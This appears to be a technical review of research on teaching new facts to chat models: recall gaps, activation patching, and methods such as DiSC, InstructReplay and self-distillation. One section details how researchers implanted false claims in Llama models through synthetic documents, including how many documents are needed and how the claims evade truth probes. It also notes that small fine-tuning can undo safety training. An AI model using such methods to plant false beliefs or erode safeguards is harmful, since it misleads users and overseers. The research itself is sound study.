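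To find out why, the researchers trained nearly 700 models on made-up facts about real and fictional people, companies, plants and other subjects. Each model learned between 20 and 4,000 facts, with about 10,000 characters of text per fact. The text consisted of articles, questions and answers, or problems with worked reasoning. The researchers kept only test questions that a model got right all five times when it had the facts in its prompt.

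Question-and-answer text worked best on almost every test. It even beat articles when the test was to fill a gap in an article or finish one of its sentences, so a mismatch between training and testing cannot fully explain why articles did worse. Missing chat formatting cannot explain it either, because the sample article that Zhao and colleagues print is an assistant's reply to a user's request. That sample gives more than a dozen figures about one shrub in two paragraphs. Zhao and colleagues suspect that models have trouble retrieving a fact from the middle of a long text. This fits Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that a model can tie a fact to the text before it instead of to its subject.

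Numbers were harder to learn than other facts. One trained model gave 912 as the number of donors to a campaign that had 578. Wrong answers nearly always had the right order of magnitude, so the models may have learned something that a right-or-wrong score doesn't measure, though a sensible guess would often be that close too. Accuracy also fell steadily as the number of facts grew, even though the amount of text grew in proportion. The training sets were small, most of them far below the millions of tokens that researchers use for synthetic documents, and the study included no base model.

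Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models*, looked for the cause inside the models. They wrote biographies of 10,000 invented people, with six facts each, and questions and answers about those facts. They trained three models of 2.8 to 4 billion parameters in two ways. Two-stage training used all the biographies first, then the questions and answers about half of the people. Mixed training used the same material shuffled together. On questions about the other half, models given mixed training scored more than 38 points higher, although both kinds of model had memorized the biographies and learned the questions they were trained on.

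The researchers then compared a model's internal state at two moments: just before it states a person's job in a biography, and just before it answers a question about that job. They trained a linear classifier to read the answer from the question states. If $A_{\text{bio}}$ is the classifier's accuracy on biography states and $A_{\text{qa}}$ its accuracy on question states, the share of stored facts that a question fails to reach is

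$$\frac{A_{\text{bio}} - A_{\text{qa}}}{A_{\text{bio}}}$$

For example, if the classifier can read 90% of jobs from the biographies but only 30% from the questions, two-thirds of the stored jobs can't be read from the questions. In Llama 3.2 3B, this share was high after two-stage training and low after mixed training for all six kinds of fact. For jobs, the two states were similar enough for reliable recall in 76% of cases after mixed training and 20% after two-stage training.

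Zhang and colleagues trace the difference to the gradients. In mixed training, the biography and the question push the model's internal state in nearly the same direction at each step. In two-stage training, nothing links the biography to the question while the model is storing the facts, and the model comes to rely on the whole biography. A question supplies little more than the person's name and the words that introduce the job. A classifier given only these kept 48% of its full-text accuracy after two-stage training and 82% after mixed training.

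The biographies always listed the facts in the same order. When the biographies were varied and shuffled, Allen-Zhu and Li's models recalled facts well without mixing, so varied documents can solve much of the same problem.

It is unclear whether any of this hurts chat models more than base models. A chat model has already been trained to answer questions before it is trained on the new documents, and Jiang and colleagues found that this order can help. Training a base model on the documents first and post-training it afterwards is closer to the two-stage schedule that did badly in their experiments.

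### Facts that a model can state but not reason with

Zhao and colleagues also found that models used new facts poorly in multi-step reasoning, even when they could state the facts and had trained on similar reasoning problems. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) measured this gap in six Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They taught each model facts from a biomedical and an academic database, 1,000 at a time, as short questions and answers. The models knew at most 6% of the facts before training and recalled at least 97% afterwards.

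Questions that required combining two of the facts were much harder, with accuracy between 5% and 18%. In one example, the training material included the facts that the gene IGFBP3 is active in the embryo and that the drug mecasermin targets IGFBP3, and the test question was which drug targets genes that are active in the embryo. Accuracy was 77% to 98% when the models were asked what two subjects had in common, probably because the right answer was often one they had already learned to give for each subject.

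To find out whether the models had the facts in an unusable place, Dai and colleagues adapted activation patching, the copying of internal states that Du and colleagues used to compare base and chat models. They ran a question that the model had failed and saved its internal state at one layer, over the tokens that name the first subject ("embryo" in the example). They then ran the same question again, wrote the saved state into a different layer, and let the remaining layers finish the computation. They repeated this for every pair of layers. The effect of copying from layer $a$ to layer $b$ is

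$$\Delta I(a,b) = I_{\text{patched}}(a,b) - I_{\text{unpatched}}$$

where $I$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The patch brings in nothing from outside the model, so a newly correct answer suggests that the model already had what it needed. On the biomedical questions, Qwen2.5 3B rose from 11.4% to 54.2%. Across all models and both databases, accuracy rose by a factor of 2.2 to 6.2.

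This count is generous because it treats a question as solved if any pair of layers gives the right answer. A model with 36 layers has 1,296 pairs, so some successes may be luck. When the researchers patched in states from unrelated questions instead, Qwen2.5 3B reached only 18.4%, but they wrote each state back into the layer it came from, which allowed only 36 attempts. A more convincing control used questions that Qwen2.5 7B had failed. Patching over the subject's name worked 64% of the time, compared with 14% at a random position in the question. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain most of the gain, though 54.2% is an upper limit that no user could reach in practice.

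The most useful patches moved states from early or late layers into the middle layers. Dai and colleagues conclude that the models combine facts in their middle layers, and that training had stored the new facts where the models could retrieve them only when asked directly. Once a model answers the training questions correctly, its loss is close to zero, so further training barely changes the model.

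As a test of this explanation, they added a term to the loss that pulls the middle-layer state of the subject's name, $h_{\text{mid}}$, towards its late-layer state, $h_{\text{late}}$:

$$L = L_{\text{answer}} + \lambda\,\frac{\lVert h_{\text{mid}} - h_{\text{late}}\rVert^2}{\lVert h_{\text{late}}\rVert^2}$$

With $\lambda = 1$, Qwen2.5 3B's accuracy on joined questions rose from 9.6% to 18.7%, while its recall of single facts stayed near 98%. The explanation seems partly right, but the model still failed about four in five joined questions.

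Letting Qwen2.5 7B write out its reasoning raised its accuracy on the biomedical questions that joined two facts from 12.4% to 39.0%, because a model that has written down the first fact can look up the second. Chat models often reason this way without being told to, so post-training may make this gap smaller, but Dai and colleagues did not compare base and chat models.

### How post-training lowers recall

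Post-training can also lower recall directly, at least for facts a model learned in pretraining. *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall* describes an entry in a 2026 contest in which models had to give every correct answer to queries such as the area of a lake or the winners of a prize, without retrieval or fine-tuning. The contest scored each answer set from 0 to 1 by its overlap with the correct set, and gave full marks for an empty set when no correct answer existed. The base version of Gemma 3 27B scored 0.6836 and the chat version scored 0.5681.

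The two systems differed in their prompts and processing as well as their weights. When the researchers ran base and chat weights through the same text-completion system, the loss was smaller and varied widely between models. They also asked each model for 100 areas, sampled 8 to 12 answers with several phrasings, and counted how often the right answer appeared at least once.

| Model | Contest score lost with chat weights | Right answer among the samples, base | Right answer among the samples, chat |
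|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.085 | 95% | 69% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.085 | 84% | 47% |
| Mistral Nemo | 0.016 | 90% | 87% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.000 | 82% | 77% |

Post-training does not always reduce recall. Gemma 2 27B lost none on the contest, while a next-generation model of the same size lost a good deal.

The researchers' evidence does not fully support their conclusion that the tuned Gemma 3 model forgot facts. A chat model's answers vary less than a base model's, so a dozen samples cover fewer of the answers it could give and may miss a right answer that has become rare. In reinforcement learning experiments by Yang, Zang and colleagues, some answers that were absent from 128 samples appeared later and became common once training rewarded them.

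It is also unclear whether the same loss applies to new facts. The contest facts were already in the weights when post-training began, and post-training may have made them harder to produce. A fact a developer teaches to a finished chat model never goes through post-training. But if the loss comes from the way a chat model answers questions in general, it would affect new facts too.

Some apparent forgetting is only a change in how a model words its answers. In *Knowing but Not Saying*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on medical exam questions, with answers that each gave an option and an explanation. The model's score on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, fell from 65.0% to 44.0% when only exact matches counted. A score that gives credit for overlapping words fell by 14 points instead of 21. Accuracy barely changed on a sample of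 the same questions in multiple-choice form.

They then examined 300 questions that the original model had answered correctly and the fine-tuned one had not. In 77% of these, the new answer was too long or in the wrong format. When the researchers put four worked examples in the prompt, the fine-tuned model got 90% of the 300 right. This is better evidence than the multiple-choice result, because a model can often pick the right option by ruling out the others. Narrow medical training is very different from the post-training that produces a chat model, so the size of the effect may not carry over. But a chat model is also wordier than its base model, which would lower its score on an exact-match test.

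### Refusals to discuss events after the cutoff

A chat model's habit of declining to discuss events after its cutoff can hide a fact it has learned. When Slocum and colleagues trained a model on claims about such events, the habit weakened, but the model still declined one question in five.

Suppose a base model and a chat model have learned equally well who designed the Tolvik Bridge, and each names Marant in 90% of the answers it gives. If the chat model also declines a fifth of the questions, and the researcher counts refusals as errors, it scores 72%, which is 18 points lower despite there being no difference in knowledge. Leaving refusals out, as Slocum and colleagues did, can overstate a model's knowledge if it declines mainly when it is unsure.

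### New claims that conflict with old knowledge

A model that has learned a new claim may still answer with the old one. Slocum and colleagues tested this by teaching Llama 3.3 70B Instruct 24 false claims, one at a time, with 40,000 synthetic documents for each. They sorted the claims by how strongly they contradict what the model already knows:

- **After the cutoff:** Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025.
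- **Before the cutoff:** the golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV tour in 2022.
- **Subtle:** Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air.
- **Egregious:** gravity follows an inverse cube law.

To test how deeply the model held each claim, the researchers did more than ask about it. Some tasks depended on the claim without mentioning it. For example, a model that had learned that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F had to write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. In other tests, they challenged the claim by telling the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from first principles, or by having another model argue against the claim over four turns.

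The trained model used and defended what it had learned, except for some of the egregious claims. Putting the same claims in the system prompt worked much less well, because the model used them at first but often abandoned them when challenged. Longer reasoning did not return the model to its original answers either. In a similar experiment, Qwen3 32B changed its position partway through its reasoning at most about 10% of the time.

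A model can use a claim it was trained on in one setting and reject it in another. After training on the false claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, the model used the law to solve physics problems, but correctly called it false when the researchers asked it to find errors in a text that stated it. Either test alone would have led to the wrong conclusion about what the model had learned.

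Agreement with the false claims about events after the cutoff shows little about learning, because the untrained model already found many of them plausible. Most of the real events were surprising, and in the false versions they had not happened. The claims about events before the cutoff and the subtle claims are better evidence, because the model started out disagreeing with them more often.

#### How much text a claim needs

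Slocum and colleagues repeated the training with 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents. Belief usually emerged between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or roughly 1 to 5 million tokens, and the egregious claims needed the most documents. For the more plausible claims, repeating a small set of documents worked nearly as well as using new ones. For one egregious claim, however, belief was 80% after training on 40,000 documents and 50% after the same number of steps on 2,000.

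The best predictor of success was the probability the model assigned to the claim before training, measured as the log probability of the false option in multiple-choice questions. This explained roughly 60% of the variation between claims on most of the tests ($r^2$ near 0.6). The model's plausibility ratings, on a scale from 1 to 10, predicted success less well. The 60% figure is rough because there were only 24 claims, and the four groups of claims differed in subject and detail as well as plausibility.

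A low starting probability means that the model needs more training, but conflict with what it already knows is probably an obstacle too. The inverse cube law conflicts with everything else the model knows about orbits and tides, and the synthetic documents left most of that knowledge in place. News from after the cutoff is the easiest case because, like the Tolvik Bridge, it often conflicts with nothing the model knows. A change to something well known, such as the head of a government, is harder.

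With the total fixed at 40,000 documents, using more varied documents made little difference to how well the models answered direct questions about a claim, but greatly improved their results on tests that required them to apply it. This may explain why these models could reason with what they had learned, while Dai and colleagues' models, trained on short questions and answers, mostly could not.

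#### Whether the model registers the claim as false

A model might learn to repeat a claim while still representing it internally as false. Slocum and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell true statements from false ones using the model's internal states. These classifiers usually labelled the new claim as true and the fact it replaced as false. The egregious claims were again the main exception. In a stricter test on Llama 3.1 8B, they taught the model 20 true and 20 false claims together and trained classifiers specifically to pick out the false ones. These classifiers caught most of the false claims but missed all of those about events after the cutoff and three of the five about earlier events.

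*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* used a different method on Qwen3 8B, a Jacobian lens, which translates the state of a middle layer into the words that state makes more likely later on. The researchers counted words such as "false" and "incorrect" in the lens's output. These words appeared when the original model processed a false claim. In models trained on documents about one claim, they appeared for other false claims but hardly at all for that one. The method detects only particular words, but its results agree with those of the classifiers.

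These experiments show that a chat model can deeply accept a plausible new claim, which is evidence against the strong view that post-training closes a model to new facts. They do not rule out a weaker effect, because Slocum and colleagues did not train a pretrained-only model for comparison. Their "base model" is Llama 3.3 70B Instruct before the extra training. A true base model might have accepted the same claims after fewer documents, or held on to the egregious ones more firmly. Nutter and colleagues did compare a base model with a chat model, but they used five false claims and a smaller model.

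### Facts that surface only when someone asks

In 2026, researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, described a recurring problem with synthetic document finetuning (SDF), based mostly on work with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models. The models recalled an implanted fact when asked about it but ignored it when carrying out a task. For example, a model might learn that European regulators prefer defensive programming but not apply this when asked to rewrite a TypeScript program.

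Documents closer to the task helped, such as ones about what European rules require when someone rewrites TypeScript services. Slocum and colleagues had added a document tag and ordinary web text to keep the fact out of unrelated answers. The Apollo researchers also dropped the tag, and sometimes the web text, so some of the problem came from the recipe. The most effective change was to put the test prompts at the start of the training documents. But this made some models write like web pages instead of assistants, and the researchers largely stopped doing it.

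The tasks may also explain part of the difference from Slocum and colleagues' results. A cake recipe has to include a temperature, but someone can easily rewrite a program without thinking of regulators. These results don't show whether a base model would have had the same problem, because the Apollo researchers published practical advice rather than a controlled comparison, and OpenAI has not released base versions of the gpt-oss models.

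### Telling failure to store from failure to answer

If a trained chat model cannot name the designer of the Tolvik Bridge, a researcher could first measure how much probability it gives to "Marant" after a new sentence written like the training documents, such as "Critics praised the Tolvik Bridge, the first major work of Ilse". If the probability is no higher than in a copy not trained on the documents, the model has probably not stored the fact in any useful form. If it is high only after sentences copied from the documents, the model has memorized text without linking the name to the bridge. If it is also high after new sentences, the model has stored the fact but does not use it to answer in chat.

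Asking the question in different ways can then narrow down the cause. A few worked examples in the prompt would fix a problem of format or length, as they did after the medical fine-tuning. Multiple-choice questions are useful only when compared with the untrained model's score, since guessing among four options gives 25%. The researcher can count refusals separately, then start the model's reply with words such as "The designer was", which makes a refusal less likely. If the right name now appears, the model had learned the fact but was not answering with it.

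For questions that need reasoning, the researcher can put the fact in the prompt. A model that still fails has a reasoning problem, whether or not it has stored the fact. A model has the kind of gap that Dai and colleagues describe if it can state the fact when asked directly but answers the reasoning question correctly only when the fact is in the prompt.

Another test is to train the model briefly on questions about other bridges from the same set of documents, without mentioning Tolvik. If the model can then name Marant, the name must already have been in its weights. A failure would prove less, because Zhang and colleagues' two-stage models had this kind of training and still could not state many facts that a classifier could read from their internal states.

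These tests can show an effect of post-training only if the researcher also runs them on the base model after the same training. If both models give "Marant" the same probability in new sentences but the chat model answers fewer questions, post-training has affected answering and not storage. If the probability rises less per document in the chat model than in the base model, even in plain text, the chat model is slower to learn the fact.

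## Teaching new facts directly to a chat model without losing its skills

A chat model that has learned who designed the Tolvik Bridge is of little use if it can no longer follow instructions. Someone training it on new documents may therefore have to stop early or take smaller steps, so the model learns less than it could. A base model has no chat skills to protect, so a trainer can train it for longer or take larger steps. This difference alone could make chat models look worse at learning facts, even if both models learned equally well from each training step.

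### What it costs to protect chat skills

Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, measured this trade-off in four chat models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on 5,000 invented news reports about changes in the world, then tested it with 500 four-choice questions about the reports. Before training, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct scored 15.5%, below the 25% expected from guessing, probably because the wrong options included the outdated facts.

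One pass of ordinary next-token training raised the score to 40.9%. It also lowered the model's score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions in ways a program can check, from 80.7% to 65.8%. The mathematics score fell from 49.9% to 24.5%, and the coding score from 78.7% to 69.5%.

The researchers then tried ten learning rates and kept the best result that lowered each of those three test scores by no more than about five points. Under this limit, the model scored 36.3% on the new facts. The limit reduced the four models' gains from the news reports by between 8% and 33%. LoRA gave a similar trade-off on Qwen2.5 7B, with 35.6% on the new facts and 75.9% on IFEval. The model could learn more, but only by losing more of its other skills.

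The losses were concentrated in instruction following, mathematics and coding, the three skills that post-training had improved most. Scores on four other tests, of reasoning and general knowledge, mostly changed little. This fits the view of Öncel and colleagues that continued pretraining causes less forgetting than older research on continual learning suggests. However, they trained only base models.

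For each model, Padmanabhan and colleagues correlated how much post-training had raised each of the seven test scores with how much the later training lowered it. Their reported figure of about 0.9 is based on three of the models, with correlations of 0.83, 0.98 and 0.94. For Qwen3 8B, the correlation was only 0.56. With seven tests per model, the correlation mostly reflects the difference between the three skills that post-training improved a lot and the four it barely changed. It is little help in identifying which of the three is most at risk.

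### Whether the model returns to its base version

Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning moves a chat model back towards its base model. Some of their best evidence comes from a reasoning test on which post-training had lowered Qwen3 8B's score from 56.5% to 47.4%. Training on the news reports, which had nothing to do with the test, raised it to 53.9%. But on MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test, training lowered the chat model's score from 34.7% to 26.9%, further from the base model's 47.4%. The return is also far from complete. On IFEval, training lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score from 85.3% to 68.1%, about a quarter of the way to its base model's 15.6%.

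The idea is older than these experiments. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, compared a language model to springs joined end to end, one for each set of training data. In their theory, further training disturbs the model's fit to each dataset in inverse proportion to the dataset's size:

$$|\mathcal{D}_i|\;\Delta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_\theta\,\|\,P_{\mathcal{D}_i}) \approx \text{constant}$$

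Here $|\mathcal{D}_i|$ is the size of dataset $i$, and $\Delta D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the change in the divergence between the model's distribution and that dataset's. If pretraining used a thousand times as much text as post-training, new training would disturb what the model learned in post-training roughly a thousand times as much as what it learned in pretraining. The formula is a rough guide at best, because the derivation assumes the model trained on all the data together, while real training happens in stages.

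To test the idea, they fine-tuned Llama 2 and Llama 3 base models and saved three checkpoints of each. Training a later checkpoint on an earlier one's answers always gave a lower loss than the reverse, for example 0.159 against 0.202 for Llama 2 7B on one instruction dataset. They also trained models on up to 10,000 safe answers or positive film reviews, then on up to 2,000 unsafe answers or negative reviews. Models given more of the first kind of training started with better scores, but their scores fell faster during the second round and ended lower. The initial fall was also steeper in larger models and in those with more pretraining.

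These results fit poorly with the idea that chat models are rigid, because they suggest that a small amount of training can undo post-training. In this theory, the part that resists change is what the model learned in pretraining, which the base model has too. However, Ji and colleagues studied tone and safety and did not try to teach any facts.

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, offer a different explanation, in which the pull depends on how narrow the model's answers are. In the simplest version of their theory, the pull on a trained behaviour is

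$$-\pi^{+}\sum_i (\tilde\pi^{+}_i)^2 \;+\; \pi^{-}\sum_i (\tilde\pi^{-}_i)^2$$

where $\pi^{+}$ is the probability that the model behaves as trained, $\pi^{-}$ is the probability that it does not, and $\tilde\pi^{+}_i$ and $\tilde\pi^{-}_i$ are the probabilities of next token $i$ in each case. A negative value means a pull away from the trained behaviour. Suppose a model behaves as trained 90% of the time, and its other answers are spread evenly over ten possible tokens. If the trained behaviour always uses the same token, the pull is −0.89. If it is also spread evenly over ten tokens, the pull is only −0.08.

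A chat model's narrow range of answers might give a new fact a lower starting probability, and it could also make the model's chat behaviour easier to lose in later training. Huang and colleagues found that a behaviour weakened by later training comes back faster than the model first learned it. This suggests that chat skills lost during factual training may take little training to restore, though their experiments did not involve factual training.

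### Distillation via split contexts

In distillation, a student model learns to match a teacher model's probabilities. The method that Padmanabhan and colleagues propose, distillation via split contexts (DiSC), uses the same chat model for both. The teacher is a frozen copy that reads the earlier part of a document, and the student has to predict the next sentence without it. For a document with sentences $s_1, \dots, s_n$ and a set $I$ of chosen sentences, the loss is

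$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DiSC}} = \frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{i\in I}\mathrm{KL}\bigl[P_T(s_i\mid s_1\cdots s_{i-1})\,\|\,P_S(s_i)\bigr]$$

where $P_T$ and $P_S$ are the teacher's and student's probabilities. At each token of $s_i$, both models have also read the sentence up to that point.

Take a document with three sentences: "Ilse Marant designed the Tolvik Bridge. It opened in May 2026. The Tolvik Bridge made Marant famous." For the third sentence, the teacher reads all three and the student only the last. After "The Tolvik Bridge made", suppose the teacher gives "Marant" a probability of 30% and the student gives it 0.1%. If all other tokens count as one group, the loss at this point is

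$$0.3\log\frac{0.3}{0.001} + 0.7\log\frac{0.7}{0.999} \approx 1.46$$

The loss falls to zero once the student also gives "Marant" 30%. At the next word, "famous", the first two sentences barely change the prediction, so the two models nearly agree and the loss is close to zero. If both gave "famous" a probability of 5%, the ordinary next-token loss would be 3.0, and training on it would push the model towards the writer's choice of word. DiSC mostly avoids training the model on such choices, which may be why it does less damage to the model's skills.

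The same example shows a weakness. The teacher can pass on a fact only after the fact has appeared in its context. When it predicts the second sentence, its context does not yet include the bridge's 2026 opening, and the date has little bearing on the third sentence. This document could teach the student who designed the bridge, but hardly when it opened. A longer report that mentioned the date again would work better.

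The table shows each model's score on the new facts, followed by its IFEval score. "Limited damage" is the result under the five-point limit, which the researchers also applied to DiSC.

| Chat model | Before training | Ordinary training | Ordinary training, limited damage | DiSC, limited damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.5 / 80.7 | 40.9 / 65.8 | 36.3 / 76.7 | 44.2 / 77.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.1 / 85.3 | 35.1 / 68.1 | 33.9 / 82.0 | 44.9 / 79.1 |
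| Qwen2.5 3B | 26.4 / 72.7 | 44.6 / 64.4 | 38.5 / 69.7 | 42.3 / 70.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 16.3 / 85.5 | 35.4 / 75.5 | 32.6 / 83.7 | 37.4 / 83.2 |

For three of the four models, DiSC taught more of the news than ordinary training did, even without the limit on damage. This suggests that the chat models were able to take in the facts. Still, every model got fewer than half of the four-choice questions right. When damage was limited, DiSC also led on a second dataset, which contained 3,226 biomedical documents. That test had only 209 questions, so a five-point lead is about ten questions.

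Padmanabhan and colleagues also tried keeping the next-token loss and adding a penalty for drifting from the original model. On Qwen2.5 7B, the penalty raised the IFEval score after training from 65.8% to only 69.8%. Having the model rephrase the documents before training did not help.

### Replaying the model's own answers

A drift penalty may fail because it applies in the wrong place. Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) tested this in *InstructReplay* with three small chat models, SmolLM3 3B, Qwen3 4B and Phi-4-mini. They fine-tuned each on 9,600 questions and answers, drawn from either technical documents on energy and engineering or recent biomedical articles. After the biomedical training, SmolLM3's accuracy on the new questions rose by 21 percentage points, but its IFEval score fell from 71% to 9%.

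Scores on four tests that require written answers fell by an average of 35 points across the three models and two subjects. Scores fell by only 0.4 points on MMLU, a knowledge test that the researchers scored by comparing the probabilities of the answer options. The median answer to an IFEval prompt shrank from 190 words to 20. When asked for a letter urging a friend to vote, all in lowercase, the trained SmolLM3 wrote one capitalized sentence of eight words.

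This looks more like a shift to the style of the training answers, which averaged about 30 tokens, than a return to the base model. Training on plain documents may therefore damage chat models in different ways than training on short answers.

In InstructReplay, the original model first answers 9,600 general prompts, and the researchers save the answers. Each training step then combines 32 questions about new facts with 32 saved answers. The loss is

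$$\mathcal{L}_D + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_h\bigl[\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p_0(\cdot\mid h)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid h)\bigr)\bigr]$$

where $\mathcal{L}_D$ is the ordinary loss on the new answers, $h$ is a general prompt with the beginning of its saved answer, and $p_0$ and $p_\theta$ are the next-token probabilities of the original model and the model in training. With $\lambda = 0.25$, the average decline on the five tests was 2.4 points, compared with 28.1 for ordinary fine-tuning. The models learned as much as before, with gains of 15.5 and 15.2 points on the new questions. LoRA did worse on both counts than InstructReplay, with a gain of 5.1 points and a decline of 13.7.

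Shi and colleagues then tried the penalty on other text. The average decline was 20.6 points when they applied it to the answers about new facts, and 9.2 points when they applied it to text that the model had generated without a prompt or chat format. The penalty seems to protect behaviour mainly in the kind of text it is applied to, which may be why a penalty on news reports did so little for Qwen2.5 7B.

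The source of the replayed answers also matters. When the researchers trained on saved answers as ordinary text, without matching the original model's full probabilities, the decline was 3.1 points with the model's own answers and 7.5 points with answers from the dataset.

The replayed prompts covered mathematics, coding and instruction following, much like the tests, so Shi and colleagues do not know whether the method also protects other behaviour, such as safety. They trained for only 300 steps. The trade-off between learning new facts and keeping existing skills was clearly better than with the best competing method on the biomedical articles, but on the engineering documents the differences could have arisen by chance.

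### Turning documents into chat exercises

Other methods rewrite the new material to resemble what a chat model saw in post-training. *Knowledge-Instruct* (Ovadia, Brief and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to list the people, companies and other entities in each document and extract facts about them. The model then makes sure each fact names its subject, removes duplicates and writes paraphrases. Finally, a simple template pairs each statement with a request. For example, a request for a fact about the Tolvik Bridge might have the answer "Ilse Marant designed the Tolvik Bridge, which opened in May 2026."

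After training with the method on documents about 23 invented companies, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answered 81.8% of open questions correctly, up from 0%, and Phi-4, a 14B chat model, answered 86.2% correctly, up from 1.2%. Continued pretraining on the original documents raised Llama's accuracy to only 4.2%, while training on the varied synthetic text from Yang, Band and colleagues' method raised it to 53.5%.

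The methods differ in when they use general instruction data as well as in format. Knowledge-Instruct mixes this data with the new facts, while the other methods used it in a second stage to repair the chat behaviour that training on documents had broken. For the synthetic-text method, the second stage improved instruction following but removed some of the new knowledge. Part of Knowledge-Instruct's lead may therefore come from avoiding a second stage rather than from its format.

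Its effect on other skills was small in the one case that Ovadia and colleagues examined, where Llama was trained on a set of news articles. Llama's average over nine general tests rose from 61.0 to 63.9, but training on general instructions alone gave 63.6, so the new facts do not explain the improvement. The school mathematics score fell from 77.6 to 75.7, while it was 65.5 after continued pretraining on the articles. None of the nine tests measured instruction following as IFEval does.

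*IKnow* (Zhang, Mai and Flek, 2025) creates the exercises without a language model, using grammar parsers to find phrases and relations in each sentence. In one exercise, the chat model fills in a missing phrase, such as "by Ilse Marant". In another, it turns a sentence into a list of relations, such as (Marant, designed, Tolvik Bridge). A third gives the model the relations and has it write the sentence.

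In their baseline, training all the weights of Llama 3.2 3B Instruct on 3,000 news articles with the next-token loss lowered its score on questions about the articles from 34.71 to 0.2. With LoRA and the same loss, the score rose to 37.19. Because the model scored 34.71 before this training, the 0.2 means that it had stopped giving usable answers, so that score is almost no evidence of which facts were in the weights.

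The collapse was also unusual, since the same full training barely changed Llama's score on scientific papers or Qwen3 1.7B's score on either set of documents. The researchers ran each experiment only once. The chat exercises beat next-token training in 19 of 24 comparisons, but usually by a few points at most. On the news articles, filling in missing phrases with LoRA gave the best score, 38.62, while filling in single missing tokens with LoRA lowered the score to 28.13. The scores measure word overlap with a reference answer, so small gains may reflect wording as much as knowledge.

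### Letting the model choose its own words

A new fact may need only one or two unfamiliar words, but training on an answer the model didn't write can make it imitate a whole unfamiliar sentence. *MixSD* (2026) avoids this by having the original chat model write the training answers. When asked who designed the bridge, the model computes two sets of next-token probabilities, one with the correct answer in the prompt and one without. Each token of the training answer has probability $\lambda$ of coming from the set computed without the correct answer, and otherwise comes from the other set.

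The choice of $\lambda$ matters because a token drawn without the correct answer may be the wrong surname. When Qwen3 8B learned invented facts about 50 entities, ordinary fine-tuning gave 100% recall but lowered its average on five general tests from 72.2 to 46.1. With $\lambda = 0.5$, recall was 97% and the average was 72.4, but raising $\lambda$ to 0.7 reduced recall to 73%. The smallest model, Qwen3 1.7B, still had its average fall from 56.5 to 40.3 at $\lambda = 0.5$.

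In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) go further and train the model on answers it writes during training without seeing the correct one. The teacher is a copy of the model with a good answer in its prompt, and the model is trained to match the teacher's probabilities. They report that the model learns more and forgets less than with ordinary fine-tuning, both for skills and for facts from Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025.

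*MixSD* found a method of this kind unreliable. On the 50 entities, the method left Qwen3 8B with a general average of 61.8, better than ordinary fine-tuning did. But it left Qwen3 1.7B with only 5.1, compared with 14.3 for ordinary fine-tuning. The smaller model may be too weak to serve as its own teacher.

These methods limit changes to a model's outputs rather than its weights. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) compared the two approaches. Matching the original model's outputs kept the score on facts the model already had at 0.91, while methods that restrict changes to the weights left it between 0.78 and 0.84. Models learned new facts roughly equally well with both approaches.

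### Restoring chat skills after training on documents

A developer can also accept the damage and repair it afterwards. In *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), the AI lab Thinking Machines taught Qwen3 8B the contents of the company's internal documents. To limit the damage, the lab mixed in general chat prompts with answers written by the original Qwen3 8B. Using at least 30% chat data preserved most of the model's instruction following, but no mixture preserved all of it. Training with LoRA taught the model less and still caused forgetting.

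After this training, the model answered general chat prompts, and the original Qwen3 8B served as the teacher. For each token in an answer, the penalty is

$$\log \pi_\theta(x_{t+1}\mid x_{1..t}) - \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(x_{t+1}\mid x_{1..t})$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability given by the model in training. If it gives a token 50% and the teacher gives it 5%, the penalty is about 2.3. The method is called on-policy because the model learns from answers that it has just written, so the teacher can correct the mistakes it actually makes.

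| Qwen3 8B | Questions about company documents | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 18% | 85% |
| Trained on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| Trained on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The same, followed by distillation | 41% | 83% |

The distillation used no company documents, yet the score on them rose by five points. The teacher was the original chat model, which had not learned the facts in those documents and so could not have supplied them. The student had probably stored some facts that were missing from its answers, although a single run cannot rule out chance. The repair also fits Huang and colleagues' finding that a weakened behaviour comes back quickly.

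Thinking Machines found that training a model on saved samples of its own answers did not have the same effect. When it did this with Qwen3 32B, the model's IFEval score fell. It attributes the drop to small batches that each differ by chance from the model's usual output, causing errors that build up. Shi and colleagues saw only a small decline when they replayed saved answers, so the size of the drop probably depends on the training settings.

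### What each method needs

None of these methods requires the base model, unlike those that train the base model and transfer its weight update to the chat model. They differ in how much a developer must prepare and in how widely researchers have tested them.

| Method | Needed besides the documents | Chat models tested | New material |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiSC | A frozen copy of the chat model | Four, 3B to 8B | 5,000 news reports; 3,226 biomedical documents |
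| InstructReplay | Questions and answers about the facts; general prompts answered once by the original model | Three, up to about 4B | 9,600 questions and answers in each of two subjects |
| Knowledge-Instruct | A language model to extract and paraphrase facts; general instruction data | Two, 8B and 14B | 23 invented companies; two other collections |
| IKnow | Grammar parsers | Two, 1.7B and 3B | 3,000 news articles; 50 scientific papers |
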